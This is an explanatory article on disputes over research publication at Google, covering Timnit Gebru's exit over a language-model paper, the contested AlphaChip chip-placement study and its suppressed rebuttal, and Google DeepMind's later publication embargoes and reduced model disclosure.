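On Thanksgiving Day, Bengio read Gebru a list of the paper's supposed faults. On 27 November, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia emailed Gebru, asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names from it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia did not engage with the reply at all.

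### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. According to Simonite, in the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. Dean similarly wrote that she had asked for the identity of every person he and Kacholia had consulted and the exact feedback, and would otherwise "leave Google and work on an end date".

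The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Gebru told its members about the order to retract the paper and urged them to stop writing documents about diversity, saying that leaders faced no consequences for ignoring such documents.

Kacholia replied on 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday in Texas, and turned down Gebru's conditions. In a passage that Simonite quoted, she wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru learned of her departure when a member of her team wrote to ask whether she had resigned. Google also cut off her company account.

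Google told Reuters that it had accepted and expedited Gebru's resignation, Dave and Dastin reported. Gebru says that Google fired her. In tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she said that she had named her conditions and planned to discuss the rest after her holiday. If Google could not meet the conditions, she wrote, "then I can work on a last date". She told NPR that people had coined the verb "resignate" for what had happened to her, meaning to announce a resignation that the person never gave. Bengio did not know of any resignation, according to Vice.

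Google's claim that Gebru resigned has some basis, since she had raised the possibility of leaving. But she had made it depend on Google's answer. Vice wrote that under California law, an employer who immediately dismisses a worker after she announces a leaving date has fired her. Gebru had not even set a date, which makes it harder still to call her email a resignation. When Google said it had "expedited" her exit, it accepted that it had chosen the timing. "Fired" therefore seems the more accurate word, even if her ultimatum made her departure likely.

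### The two-week rule

Besides his scientific objections, Dean also complained that the authors had given a day's notice instead of two weeks. If Google normally enforced the two-week rule, the authors had taken a risk by submitting late, and the order to withdraw would look less like a reaction to what they had written.

Google Walkout for Real Change answered with the internal analysis mentioned earlier, in which 41% of approvals came after the deadline. The Verge (2020) said it had reviewed the analysis, according to a copy of its article on an unofficial site. The article also quoted Gebru's team as saying Google applied its review policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". Neither Vice nor The Verge reported the sample size or how many authors had given two weeks' notice.

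The data don't show how often authors broke Dean's rule, because they record when Google approved papers and the rule concerns when authors hand them in for review. The 41% could include both a paper that arrived the night before the deadline and one that had waited a month for a reviewer. The data do suggest that Google often let authors submit papers before it had approved them, because otherwise almost no approvals would have come after the deadline.

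The data also don't show why Google invoked the rule here. Managers may let late papers through because most are harmless, and look again only when somebody objects. That would be selective enforcement, but not necessarily retaliation against a particular author. A fairer test would compare the parrots paper with other late papers that drew objections at Google, to see whether their authors had a chance to revise. The Walkout group's figures, as reported, don't include this comparison.

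The paper on extracting training data, from the same months, also described a weakness of large language models, but Google's reviewers negotiated over the wording and let it appear with the company's name on it. Google could evidently settle its objections to an awkward paper by editing when it wanted to.

Lateness does not explain the order well in any case, because Google's reviewers had far more than two weeks. Two weeks from 7 October was 21 October, and Kacholia gave the order four weeks later. SouthGATV's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* noted that the conference had not yet decided whether to accept the paper. Gebru's colleagues wrote that the camera-ready deadline was still more than a month away. Google could have asked for changes in November and checked them before the paper appeared.

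### Feedback that the author could not read

Dean wrote that the authors "were given feedback about why" the paper had failed. Gebru's colleagues wrote that the company's leaders had provided no written feedback and no chance to discuss the concerns with the people who had raised them. Both statements can be literally true, because Kacholia had given Bengio a document and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. Gebru described it as a "privileged and confidential document to HR" and said she was not allowed to know who had contributed to it.

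Academic authors are used to getting anonymous criticism in writing, but Gebru had to work from her own notes of what she heard. Her six-page reply addressed what she described to MIT Technology Review as "whatever feedback I can gather".

Gebru and her co-authors had already sent the draft for criticism to developers and users of large language models, researchers who worked on bias, and people likely to disagree. They were keeping a list of the comments they still had to address. Gebru also told the magazine that public-relations and policy staff had previously "watered down" her team's results by objecting to particular wording. She expected them to do the same with this paper and kept asking whether she should add or remove a section. She had not seen Google order a retraction before without offering edits to accept or refuse.

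Google sent the criticism through human resources, which made the dispute worse. That department deals with employees' conduct, so its involvement suggested that managers saw the paper as a personnel problem. Lawyers usually use "privileged" for communications that a company can withhold from a court, so the word suggests that someone was also preparing for a legal dispute. Gebru asked colleagues whether this was standard procedure or happened only to "people like me who are constantly dehumanized". No public record shows how often Google handled papers this way.

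According to Simonite, Google later explained the secrecy by saying that managers had feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. The fear had some basis, since she complained to a large mailing list within days, but she might have had less to complain about if they had sent her the comments. Google could also have protected the reviewers by removing their names before giving her the text.

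### Which explanation fits

The order to withdraw the paper came twelve days before Gebru sent her conditions and her message to the mailing list, both on 1 December. Neither can explain the order, so it needs a separate explanation from the end of her employment.

The paper's content is the best explanation for the order. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, Bengio read her a document containing a complaint that the paper was too bleak about language models and a claim that all of Google's own uses of them were "engineered to avoid" the problems the paper described. That claim is a defence of Google's products, and Dean did not mention it in his email to staff. If her notes are accurate, Google was reviewing the paper for reputational risk, whatever the merits of the company's scientific objections.

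Kacholia's offer to let the paper go ahead without the Google employees' names also fits this explanation. The criticism would still have appeared, but it would no longer have come from Google's own experts. However, a research manager who thought a survey was poor might make the same offer to keep the company's name off weak work.

Meredith Whittaker, the faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University and a former Google employee, told Vice that Google wanted to protect the revenue it earned with large language models. Search had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter. A literature survey seems unlikely to have threatened much of that revenue, but the managers of a profitable product may object to criticism long before it costs them any money.

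Simonite reported that some people at Google suspected that teams with closer ties to the products thought Gebru and her co-authors were intruding on their work. In September 2020, 40 employees had met to discuss the future of language models. Two other "responsible AI" teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. Simonite did not name anyone who had admitted to such a motive.

There is better evidence that Gebru was dismissed for criticising the company's diversity programmes, because Kacholia cited her mailing-list message in the email that ended her employment. Gebru had been in conflict with the company over such issues since 2018. Two months after joining that year, she complained on the same list about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women, and Dean and a human-resources representative called her to a meeting. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document on how Google's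 research teams treated women. When a man she and a colleague had warned Dean about accused them of defamation, Google's lawyers advised them to find their own counsel, and they did. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm".

This history may be why managers were so inflexible with her in November. This explanation is hard to separate from Gebru's claim that racism and sexism contributed to her exit, because many of the complaints that made her unpopular with managers were about how Google treated women and Black employees.

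Gebru's conditions gave Google a reason to part with her, and many companies would refuse to identify confidential reviewers under threat of resignation. But the conditions don't explain why Google acted so quickly, since she had offered to stay long enough for a handover. Google most likely rejected the paper because of its content, then used the conditions to remove an employee whose public criticism its managers would no longer tolerate. Gebru was less certain. She told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper", and that her managers may have been surprised that she resisted at all.

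### The protest and Pichai's memo

Google Walkout for Real Change published an open letter supporting Gebru on 3 December. The letter described the company's conduct as "unprecedented research censorship" and "an act of retaliation". According to ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*, it said the claim of a resignation was false and that executives had used the mailing-list message as a pretext. It called for Dean and his colleagues to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had rejected the paper.

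Data Center Dynamics initially counted 415 signatures from Google employees and 521 from academics and other supporters. By 15 December, the totals had passed 2,600 and 4,300, MIT Technology Review reported. Most signatories could not have known how Google had handled the paper, so the totals are better evidence of distrust of the company than of the facts of the case. Critics had other grounds for distrust. On the day Gebru left, the National Labor Relations Board, a US labour agency, accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who had helped to organise protests, Fortune (2020) reported.

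VentureBeat reported that some outside researchers had begun refusing to review Google's AI papers for conferences until the company changed its position on Gebru. A large boycott could have made it harder for Google to publish, though it would have hurt authors who had nothing to do with the decision.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent a memo to all staff on Wednesday 9 December. He apologised that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and promised a review of the events that led to it, including how Google could have "led a more respectful process", as NDTV reported. He wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman "left Google unhappily", but he did not call the departure a firing or a resignation. The memo made the dispute worse, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). Pichai had apologised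 for the effects of the decision without saying that it was wrong, so the memo brought Google no closer to reversing Gebru's exit or the order to withdraw the paper.

A week later, on 16 December, Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist, sent Pichai a letter on behalf of the Ethical AI team. The team wanted Google to remove Kacholia from its chain of management and to offer Gebru a higher position than the one she had lost. It also asked for apologies from Dean and Kacholia, a public commitment to research integrity, and a guarantee that Google would not harm employees who had spoken up for her. Fortune quoted the team as writing that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests". CNN, in a report carried by CTV News, confirmed that the letter was authentic and said that Google did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

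## Promised reforms and new disputes in 2021 and 2022

Google closed its inquiry into Gebru's exit on 19 February 2021, ten weeks after Pichai had promised it. The company told employees about several policy changes but declined to say what it had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the inquiry had examined the order to withdraw the paper or only how managers had treated Gebru. Dean wrote to staff that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and apologised. The Verge noted that he did not call Gebru's exit a firing.

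### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Hours after Dean's apology, Google fired Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) reported that the company had cut off her access to the corporate network in January. A source told Axios that she had been running automated scripts through her messages to find examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Shortly before the investigation began, she had told the company in an email that firing Gebru was "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision", according to VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell*.

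Google said in a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) that it had fired Mitchell for repeatedly violating its code of conduct and security policies, including by the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race & gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

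The two explanations are compatible, since Google described what she did and Mitchell described why. Many employers would dismiss a manager for sending colleagues' private data outside the company, whatever her motive. But Google did not publish its review of her conduct, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the files were or whether other employees had kept their jobs after doing the same. Her dismissal is weak evidence about how Google reviewed papers, but it removed one of the few employees who had criticised that review on the record. Samy Bengio, whom both women considered an ally, resigned on 6 April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*).

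### What Google promised to change

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, the engineering executive who had asked for a copy of the parrots paper in 2020. Grant and Bass (2021) wrote that she would report to Dean, which left the teams under the executive who had refused the paper. Alex Hanna said that the Ethical AI team was the last to know about the reorganisation.

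*Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported the plans for research review from a recording of a staff meeting on 19 February. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and that most papers would not need extra vetting. Dean had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the "sensitive topics" rules. Ghahramani told staff about the discomfort of self-critical research, "We need to be comfortable with that discomfort."

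| Promised change | What would show that Google made it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A more streamlined process for publishing research | The new rules, or approval times before and after | Google declined to give The Verge the updated policies |
| Clearer rules for "sensitive" research | The revised list of subjects, and who decides | No published version known |
| A risk questionnaire by the end of June 2021 | The form, and the share of papers it sends to extra review | Johnson's statement that a trial was under way |
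| An outside assessment of racial equity in the AI division | The consultants' report or recommendations | No published report known |

Google also promised to tie vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, hire more staff to work on employee retention and adopt new procedures for sensitive employee departures. To check whether Google kept these promises, outsiders would need the diversity goals and results, the staffing figures and the text of the procedures. Google refused to share any of these, as well as its updated policies.

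None of the reported changes, including a faster process, would have let Gebru know who had objected to her paper or read the objections, as she had asked. Dean gave staff a more specific criticism of the paper than he had in December. He said that it was wrong to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". This was evidently the carbon estimate that he and his co-authors corrected in print two months later. Gebru replied that it was "a really bad look" for Google to be so defensive about a paper that many of its peers had cited.

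### The claim about chip design

A dispute over another Google paper shows how review worked after the promised changes were due. It began with a June 2021 study in *Nature* on how to arrange the parts of a computer chip. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led the research, and Dean was a co-author. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

Engineers design a large chip in blocks. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are big components such as memory arrays, and hundreds of thousands of much smaller standard cells. The position of the macros affects how long the wires must be and how fast the chip can run. A block has far too many possible layouts for engineers to try them all.

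AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. It divides the block into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Other software then positions the standard cells in clusters and scores the layout by its "proxy cost", a quick substitute for the slow work of finishing the design and measuring it. With the weights used in later outside tests, the formula is:

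proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is. A layout with a lower cost gets a higher reward. Google's researchers first trained the program for 48 hours on 20 practice blocks so that the training would carry over to new blocks. They claimed in *Nature* that it could produce, in under six hours, layouts that matched or beat human designs in power use, performance and area. They also reported that it outperformed two kinds of existing software.

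RePlAce, an academic program, treats the components as electric charges that push each other apart. Simulated annealing, a much older technique, starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps changes that make the layout worse, but less often as it runs. Its results depend heavily on how well the engineer sets it up, so a researcher can make a new method look better by comparing it with poorly tuned simulated annealing.

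### The internal rebuttal

Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineering manager with a doctorate in chip-design automation, had been assessing whether the company could sell the method. He gave his account in a sworn court complaint, the *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which contains only his side.

Chatterjee says he told Dean and others in October 2020 that simulated annealing seemed to "reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. A further study in March 2021 found that the two methods reached similar results on most blocks, but that annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. He says that a member of the AlphaChip team reproduced those results. Two co-authors of an earlier version of the paper who shared his doubts were missing from the *Nature* author list. Android Police's *Google fires another researcher as it confronts challenges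 with AI* also reported this change.

Chatterjee also alleges that Google submitted the paper to *Nature* in November 2020 without putting it through PubApprove, its usual approval system. If so, Dean's own paper skipped the process weeks before he told staff that every outside submission goes through review. Google had posted a preprint that April, so someone may have thought an earlier approval still applied.

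In 2021 Chatterjee, three other Google employees and some outside scientists wrote a rebuttal, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". They reported that RePlAce produced 26% better wire length on public test designs with about 100,000 times less computing. They also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing on Google's own measure. Even when they trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on the test blocks and then for six more hours, it did not beat six hours of annealing. They thought AlphaChip's coarse grid was partly responsible, because it forced small macros further apart than necessary.

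### The refusal

On about 1 November 2021, the authors asked for permission to publish. Jay Yagnik, a vice president, set up a special committee to decide. Its chair, Jon Orwant, reported up to Dean, according to the complaint, and Chatterjee objected that the committee was not independent.

The committee refused to approve the rebuttal for publication. Chatterjee dates the decision to 23 March 2022, while Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the *Nature* paper, date it to February. Google told Reuters that the rebuttal did not meet its standards (Inquirer, *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*). Orwant later gave fuller reasons in a sworn declaration, quoted in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). He stated that the rebuttal's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". He also said that another Google team had reproduced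 AlphaChip's published results, which cast doubt on the much worse results in the rebuttal.

Goldie and colleagues also say they gave the committee one-line scripts with which AlphaChip did significantly better than in the draft and beat the draft's simulated annealing. If they are right, the rebuttal was seriously flawed because it tested a badly run version of the method it criticised. However, the scripts' results are not public, and this account comes from the researchers whose paper was under attack.

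The committee may have been open to a revised draft at some point. In an email of 18 February 2022, Chatterjee complained about "[n]ot publishing our paper before further experiments are conducted", which suggests that someone had asked for more experiments.

### Chatterjee's dismissal and lawsuit

When the committee refused, Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google fired him that month. PYMNTS's *Google fires another AI researcher* reports that Google told the New York Times it had "terminated" him "with cause". Google declined to tell Reuters what the cause was. Chatterjee's complaint dates the firing to 23 May, but he had already sued on 6 May, so he probably meant 23 March, the day the committee refused.

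The complaint quotes a written warning from April 2021 that gives some idea of Google's reasons. It accused Chatterjee of criticising another team's research unprofessionally and of "making uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*, Goldie told the New York Times that he had spread misinformation about her and Mirhoseini for years. A Google investigator declared in court papers that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud, but Chatterjee denies saying so.

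He argues that he was a whistleblower. Google was negotiating a cloud-computing deal with a company that made chip-design software, and he feared exaggerated claims about AlphaChip would help win it. He values the deal at $120 million. He also says that Amir Yazdanbakhsh, who co-wrote the rebuttal, lost a promotion partly because of the time he had spent on it.

In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected Google's request to throw out the case, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). A judge at that stage asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that they were true. The suit was also unlikely to settle the dispute over the paper, because Chatterjee expressly did not claim that the refusal to publish had harmed him as an employee.

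### Outside tests and Nature's investigation

Someone posted the rebuttal online anonymously in March 2022, and two Google employees confirmed to Reuters that it was authentic. Chatterjee denies leaking it. Ghahramani, whom Dean had asked to clarify Google's review rules, wrote on Twitter that April that the *Nature* work had been "independently replicated" and "open-sourced", according to the complaint. He was apparently referring to the replication by another Google team.

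Google had released code for AlphaChip in January 2022, but outside researchers did not have access to some of the code and most of the data. Communications of the ACM also discussed this problem. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and reported in 2023 that AlphaChip did not clearly beat older methods. The study's senior author, Andrew Kahng, had helped to create RePlAce.

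*Nature* added a note in September 2023 saying that it was investigating the paper, and began a second peer review. In April 2024 one of its editors told the researchers there was "little that actually needs correcting", according to Goldie and colleagues. In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum. The outcome favours Google's researchers, but they wrote the addendum, and the editor's remark comes from private correspondence that they chose to quote.

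Goldie and colleagues objected that Kahng's group had skipped the practice training, which was AlphaChip's main advantage. They said the group had also used 26 parallel programs to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested on outdated kinds of chip. Goldie and colleagues also pointed out that Igor Markov, who published a long critique of AlphaChip in 2024, had not disclosed that he co-wrote the rebuttal Google refused, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

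The best evidence offered for AlphaChip is that Google uses it. Engineers adopted 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Google would be very unlikely to risk such expensive chips to protect a paper. But Google's use of the layouts doesn't show that well-tuned annealing would have done worse on the same blocks.

Goldie and colleagues also cite a blind comparison from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 of 20 blocks and another on 15. Chatterjee appears to describe the same study in his complaint. He says the 13 blocks AlphaChip won outright involved eight different versions of the program, and that over a third of one competitor's runs had failed.

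Cheng, Kahng and colleagues answered most of the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025). They started from a trained model that Google had released, used 256 experience-gathering programs, did twice the recommended amount of training and added more modern chip designs. Their runs scored better than Google's reference result on Google's public test block, so the researchers were probably running AlphaChip correctly.

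Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine tests, and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine, but AlphaChip did better on timing in six. The results for one design, a processor called BlackParrot, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Total timing shortfall, in nanoseconds |
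|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 100 | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 87 | 3,013 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 78 | 322 |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 70 | 356 |

Lower is better in every column. The human expert had the worst proxy cost but the best timing, so a method can score better on Google's measure and still produce a slower chip. That weakens both the rebuttal's comparison with annealing and the case for AlphaChip. However, by the group's count, annealing needed only 896 processor-hours for this design, compared with 21,507 for AlphaChip.

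These tests cannot settle how AlphaChip performed on Google's own chips, because the blocks used in the main *Nature* results are secret. Later researchers credit AlphaChip with starting a line of work but are not convinced it solved the layout problem. *DiversePlace* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes AlphaChip and its early successors as slow and often weak at handling large designs or producing valid layouts.

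### Whether quality explains the refusal

The committee had a plausible scientific objection. If a few lines of code made AlphaChip perform much better, the rebuttal's experiments needed to be rerun, and a good journal would probably have said so. The later tests do not show that the rebuttal's figures for AlphaChip were right.

They do support the rebuttal's broader point that Google had compared its method with weak versions of older methods. Cheng and colleagues based their annealing program on the description in the rebuttal, which they could read only because someone had leaked it. Because the rebuttal was useful to other researchers, it deserved a chance at revision, even if its numbers for AlphaChip were wrong.

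Quality was therefore probably a reason for the refusal, but unlikely to be the only one. Google held the rebuttal for almost five months while a special committee examined its experiments. If Chatterjee is right about PubApprove, the paper that the rebuttal criticised had reached *Nature* without even Google's ordinary check. A journal would also have tried to find a referee who did not report to one of the criticised authors.

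## Competition and embargoes at Google DeepMind since 2023

In the disputes of 2020 and 2021, Google's managers held papers back apparently because they feared embarrassment or legal trouble. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave them another reason, because by early 2023 they also feared that Google's papers were helping a competitor.

Concern about reputation had already slowed Google's product releases. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reported that current and former employees described executives as wary of public AI demonstrations because these could hurt the company's reputation and its search-advertising business. OpenAI then drew public attention with a chatbot built on Google's transformer design. Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business, according to Fortune (2026).

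### Dean's announcement in February 2023

In May 2023, The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean had told a quarterly meeting of Google's research division that February that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. Dean reportedly said that OpenAI kept up with Google by reading its scientific papers. The Post cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting.

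Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* repeated the Post's account and does not independently confirm it. Fox asked Google for comment but printed no reply. The evidence for this account is therefore weaker than for the February 2021 staff meeting, which Reuters heard on a recording.

Google cannot have applied the rule literally to everything. Some research, such as a mathematical proof or a study of why a product fails, may never become a product. The Post noted that Dean's department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and Google's researchers kept publishing in large numbers after the meeting. Managers presumably reserved the rule for work with an obvious commercial use, but no one has published its text or explained who decides when a finding has been in a product for long enough.

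OpenAI was also becoming more secretive. According to Fox, its cofounder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that it had been wrong to share research so openly, because future AI would be too powerful. OpenAI's secrecy strengthened Dean's argument, because a company that publishes in the hope of learning from others gains much less if its main rival reads everything and publishes little. But Google had profited from outsiders' improvements to the transformer, and it would lose that kind of help with any design it kept to itself.

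### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it was merging Google Brain with DeepMind. Sundar Pichai wrote that a single team with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the new laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Dean became its chief scientist.

In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. He promised "AI research and products" that would improve billions of lives, and added a vice president of product to his leadership team. He also announced a Scientific Board, led by the longtime DeepMind researcher Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the laboratory's research. Hassabis did not mention publication, and it is unclear whether the board has ever had a say over individual papers.

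Many researchers had joined DeepMind for something close to academic freedom. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) quotes a former engineer as saying that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The main product was Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot of the same name.

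ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the laboratory's stricter publication policy to the merger. The merger cannot have started Google's wider change in policy, because Dean had announced his rule two months earlier, to a division that did not include DeepMind. But it may have extended the same approach to DeepMind's researchers. No public document links Dean's rule to the embargo DeepMind staff described in 2025.

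### What Google discloses about its models

Readers can check part of this change without relying on anonymous sources by comparing what Google has published about its language models, including how many parameters each model has, how much data and what kinds of data Google trained it on, and how the network is built.

Google disclosed the size, design, training data and hardware of PaLM, a language model it announced in April 2022. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote that it had 540 billion parameters. They called it a "dense" transformer, meaning that it uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, and said that it computes two kinds of layer in parallel to save time. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own chips. The training data came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and the code-sharing site GitHub. About 22% of the data was not in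 English and 5% was code. The data amounted to 780 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, according to Synced (2022).

An outsider can estimate the computing behind such a model with a common rule of thumb. Each parameter needs about two arithmetic operations per token to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴

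Anyone who knows the chips' speed and power consumption can estimate the cost or carbon emissions. The 2019 carbon estimate that Dean criticized was wrong because outsiders lacked this kind of detail.

Google described PaLM 2 in a technical report in May 2023, three months after Dean's meeting. The report didn't give the number of parameters or tokens, so readers can't do the calculation for PaLM 2.

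*Gemini 2.5*, a long technical report by Google's Gemini Team from July 2025, leaves the same gaps. It describes the models as "sparse mixture-of-experts" transformers, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A reader would need the number of parameters active for each token to estimate the computing, but the methods section gives neither that number nor the total. The report lists the kinds of training data without amounts or proportions. It names the type of chip and mentions "multiple" groups of 8,960 chips, but does not give the number of groups or the length of the training run.

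| | PaLM (2022) | PaLM 2 (2023) | Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Amount of training data | 780 billion tokens | Not given | Not given |
| Kinds of training data | Listed, with shares for code and for languages other than English | Listed, without an overall breakdown | Listed, without shares |
| Architecture | Dense transformer, with the main design changes | Transformer, few details | Mixture-of-experts transformer, few details |

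The Gemini Team credits part of the models' improvement to "developments to the model architecture" but does not identify them. It is similarly vague about changes to the reinforcement learning that helped the models reason. Competitors would probably want these details most.

*Gemini 2.5* gives much more detail about hardware failures, which interrupted training several times an hour. When hardware fails, Google's system continues on fewer chips, which causes a delay of tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. It also repeats any training step that looks suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. Other companies that train on thousands of chips could use these ideas, so Google evidently still publishes some information that could help a rival.

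Google has issued model cards for its more recent models. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information about training data than earlier cards had given. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the card for a model released in February 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture and data. Readers can update the comparison by checking the same points in the card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists with a revision date of 13 October 2026.

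This comparison is limited as evidence about pre-publication review. Companies write such reports to introduce products, so a missing number does not mean that a reviewer overruled a researcher. Fox pointed out that developers may face lawsuits over copyrighted training material, which gives them a reason other than competition to be vague about data. But that risk does not explain why Google also left out the parameter count, while competition explains both omissions.

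Google's rival OpenAI made similar choices. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard by university researchers, checks whether companies disclose certain facts about their main model. Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 both scored 20% on data and 14% on computing, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 40% and 57%.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Google lost 6 points, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. The team had replaced many of the questions, so some of the decline may come from a harder test. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The results suggest that Google was following the industry, or at least no more secretive than its closest competitors.

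### The embargo reported in 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The details below come from other outlets' summaries of that article, which disagree in places. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

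Researchers now needed several people's approval to publish, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* explained that the embargo applied to work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) that the laboratory considered "strategic".

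Summaries differ on how long the embargo lasted and which papers it covered. ITdaily described delays of "up to six months" for some papers. ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* (the headline begins "Is even criticism of Gemini forbidden?") gave six months as the minimum and did not limit it to one class of paper. Nolan later described a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The narrower version is more likely, because several outlets give it and because an embargo on everything would have left an obvious gap in the laboratory's output. None of these outlets reported whether the six months start when a paper is finished or when it is approved.

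The scientists also said that the laboratory held back papers because of their findings. Some showed Gemini performing worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another analysed security flaws in OpenAI's technology. ZDNet Korea reported that managers held back the security paper because it might look like retaliation, and ITdaily reported that they did not want to appear "hostile". Sherwood News also mentioned both kinds of paper in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

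A comparison with GPT-4 would not help OpenAI build a better model; at most, its sales staff could quote it. Competitive review in this case looks much like the older reputational review, concerned with how customers and investors would see Google. The decision to stop the paper on OpenAI's flaws had even less to do with trade secrets, because publishing it would have hurt a competitor. Managers may have feared that OpenAI's researchers would retaliate by publishing Gemini's flaws. Competition had become the main reason for holding papers back, but Google still worried about how its research would look.

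### Approvals, delays and refusals

Each extra approval lets one more person stop a paper or ask for changes. If each reviewer independently approved 90% of papers, only about 66% would pass a review that required four approvals. Real reviewers often share the same objections, so the effect would usually be smaller.

Researchers can eventually publish an embargoed paper, but they may miss a conference deadline and lose credit for a discovery if another group publishes first. If Google DeepMind refuses permission, they cannot publish the paper at all. Researchers who cannot publish have little to show a future employer, and one scientist told the Financial Times that this could end a career, according to ITdaily.

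Google DeepMind has acknowledged a change of policy, but all the specifics in the reports come from the Financial Times's unnamed sources.

| Reported restriction | Evidence | What DeepMind said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Several approvals before publication | Unnamed current and former scientists | Acknowledged that it had changed its policy, without giving details in these summaries |
| Six-month embargo on strategic papers | Unnamed current and former scientists | No direct confirmation or denial in these summaries |
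| Withholding papers that show Gemini's weaknesses | Three unnamed former scientists, on the laboratory's reluctance to release them | Said that it still publishes a great deal |
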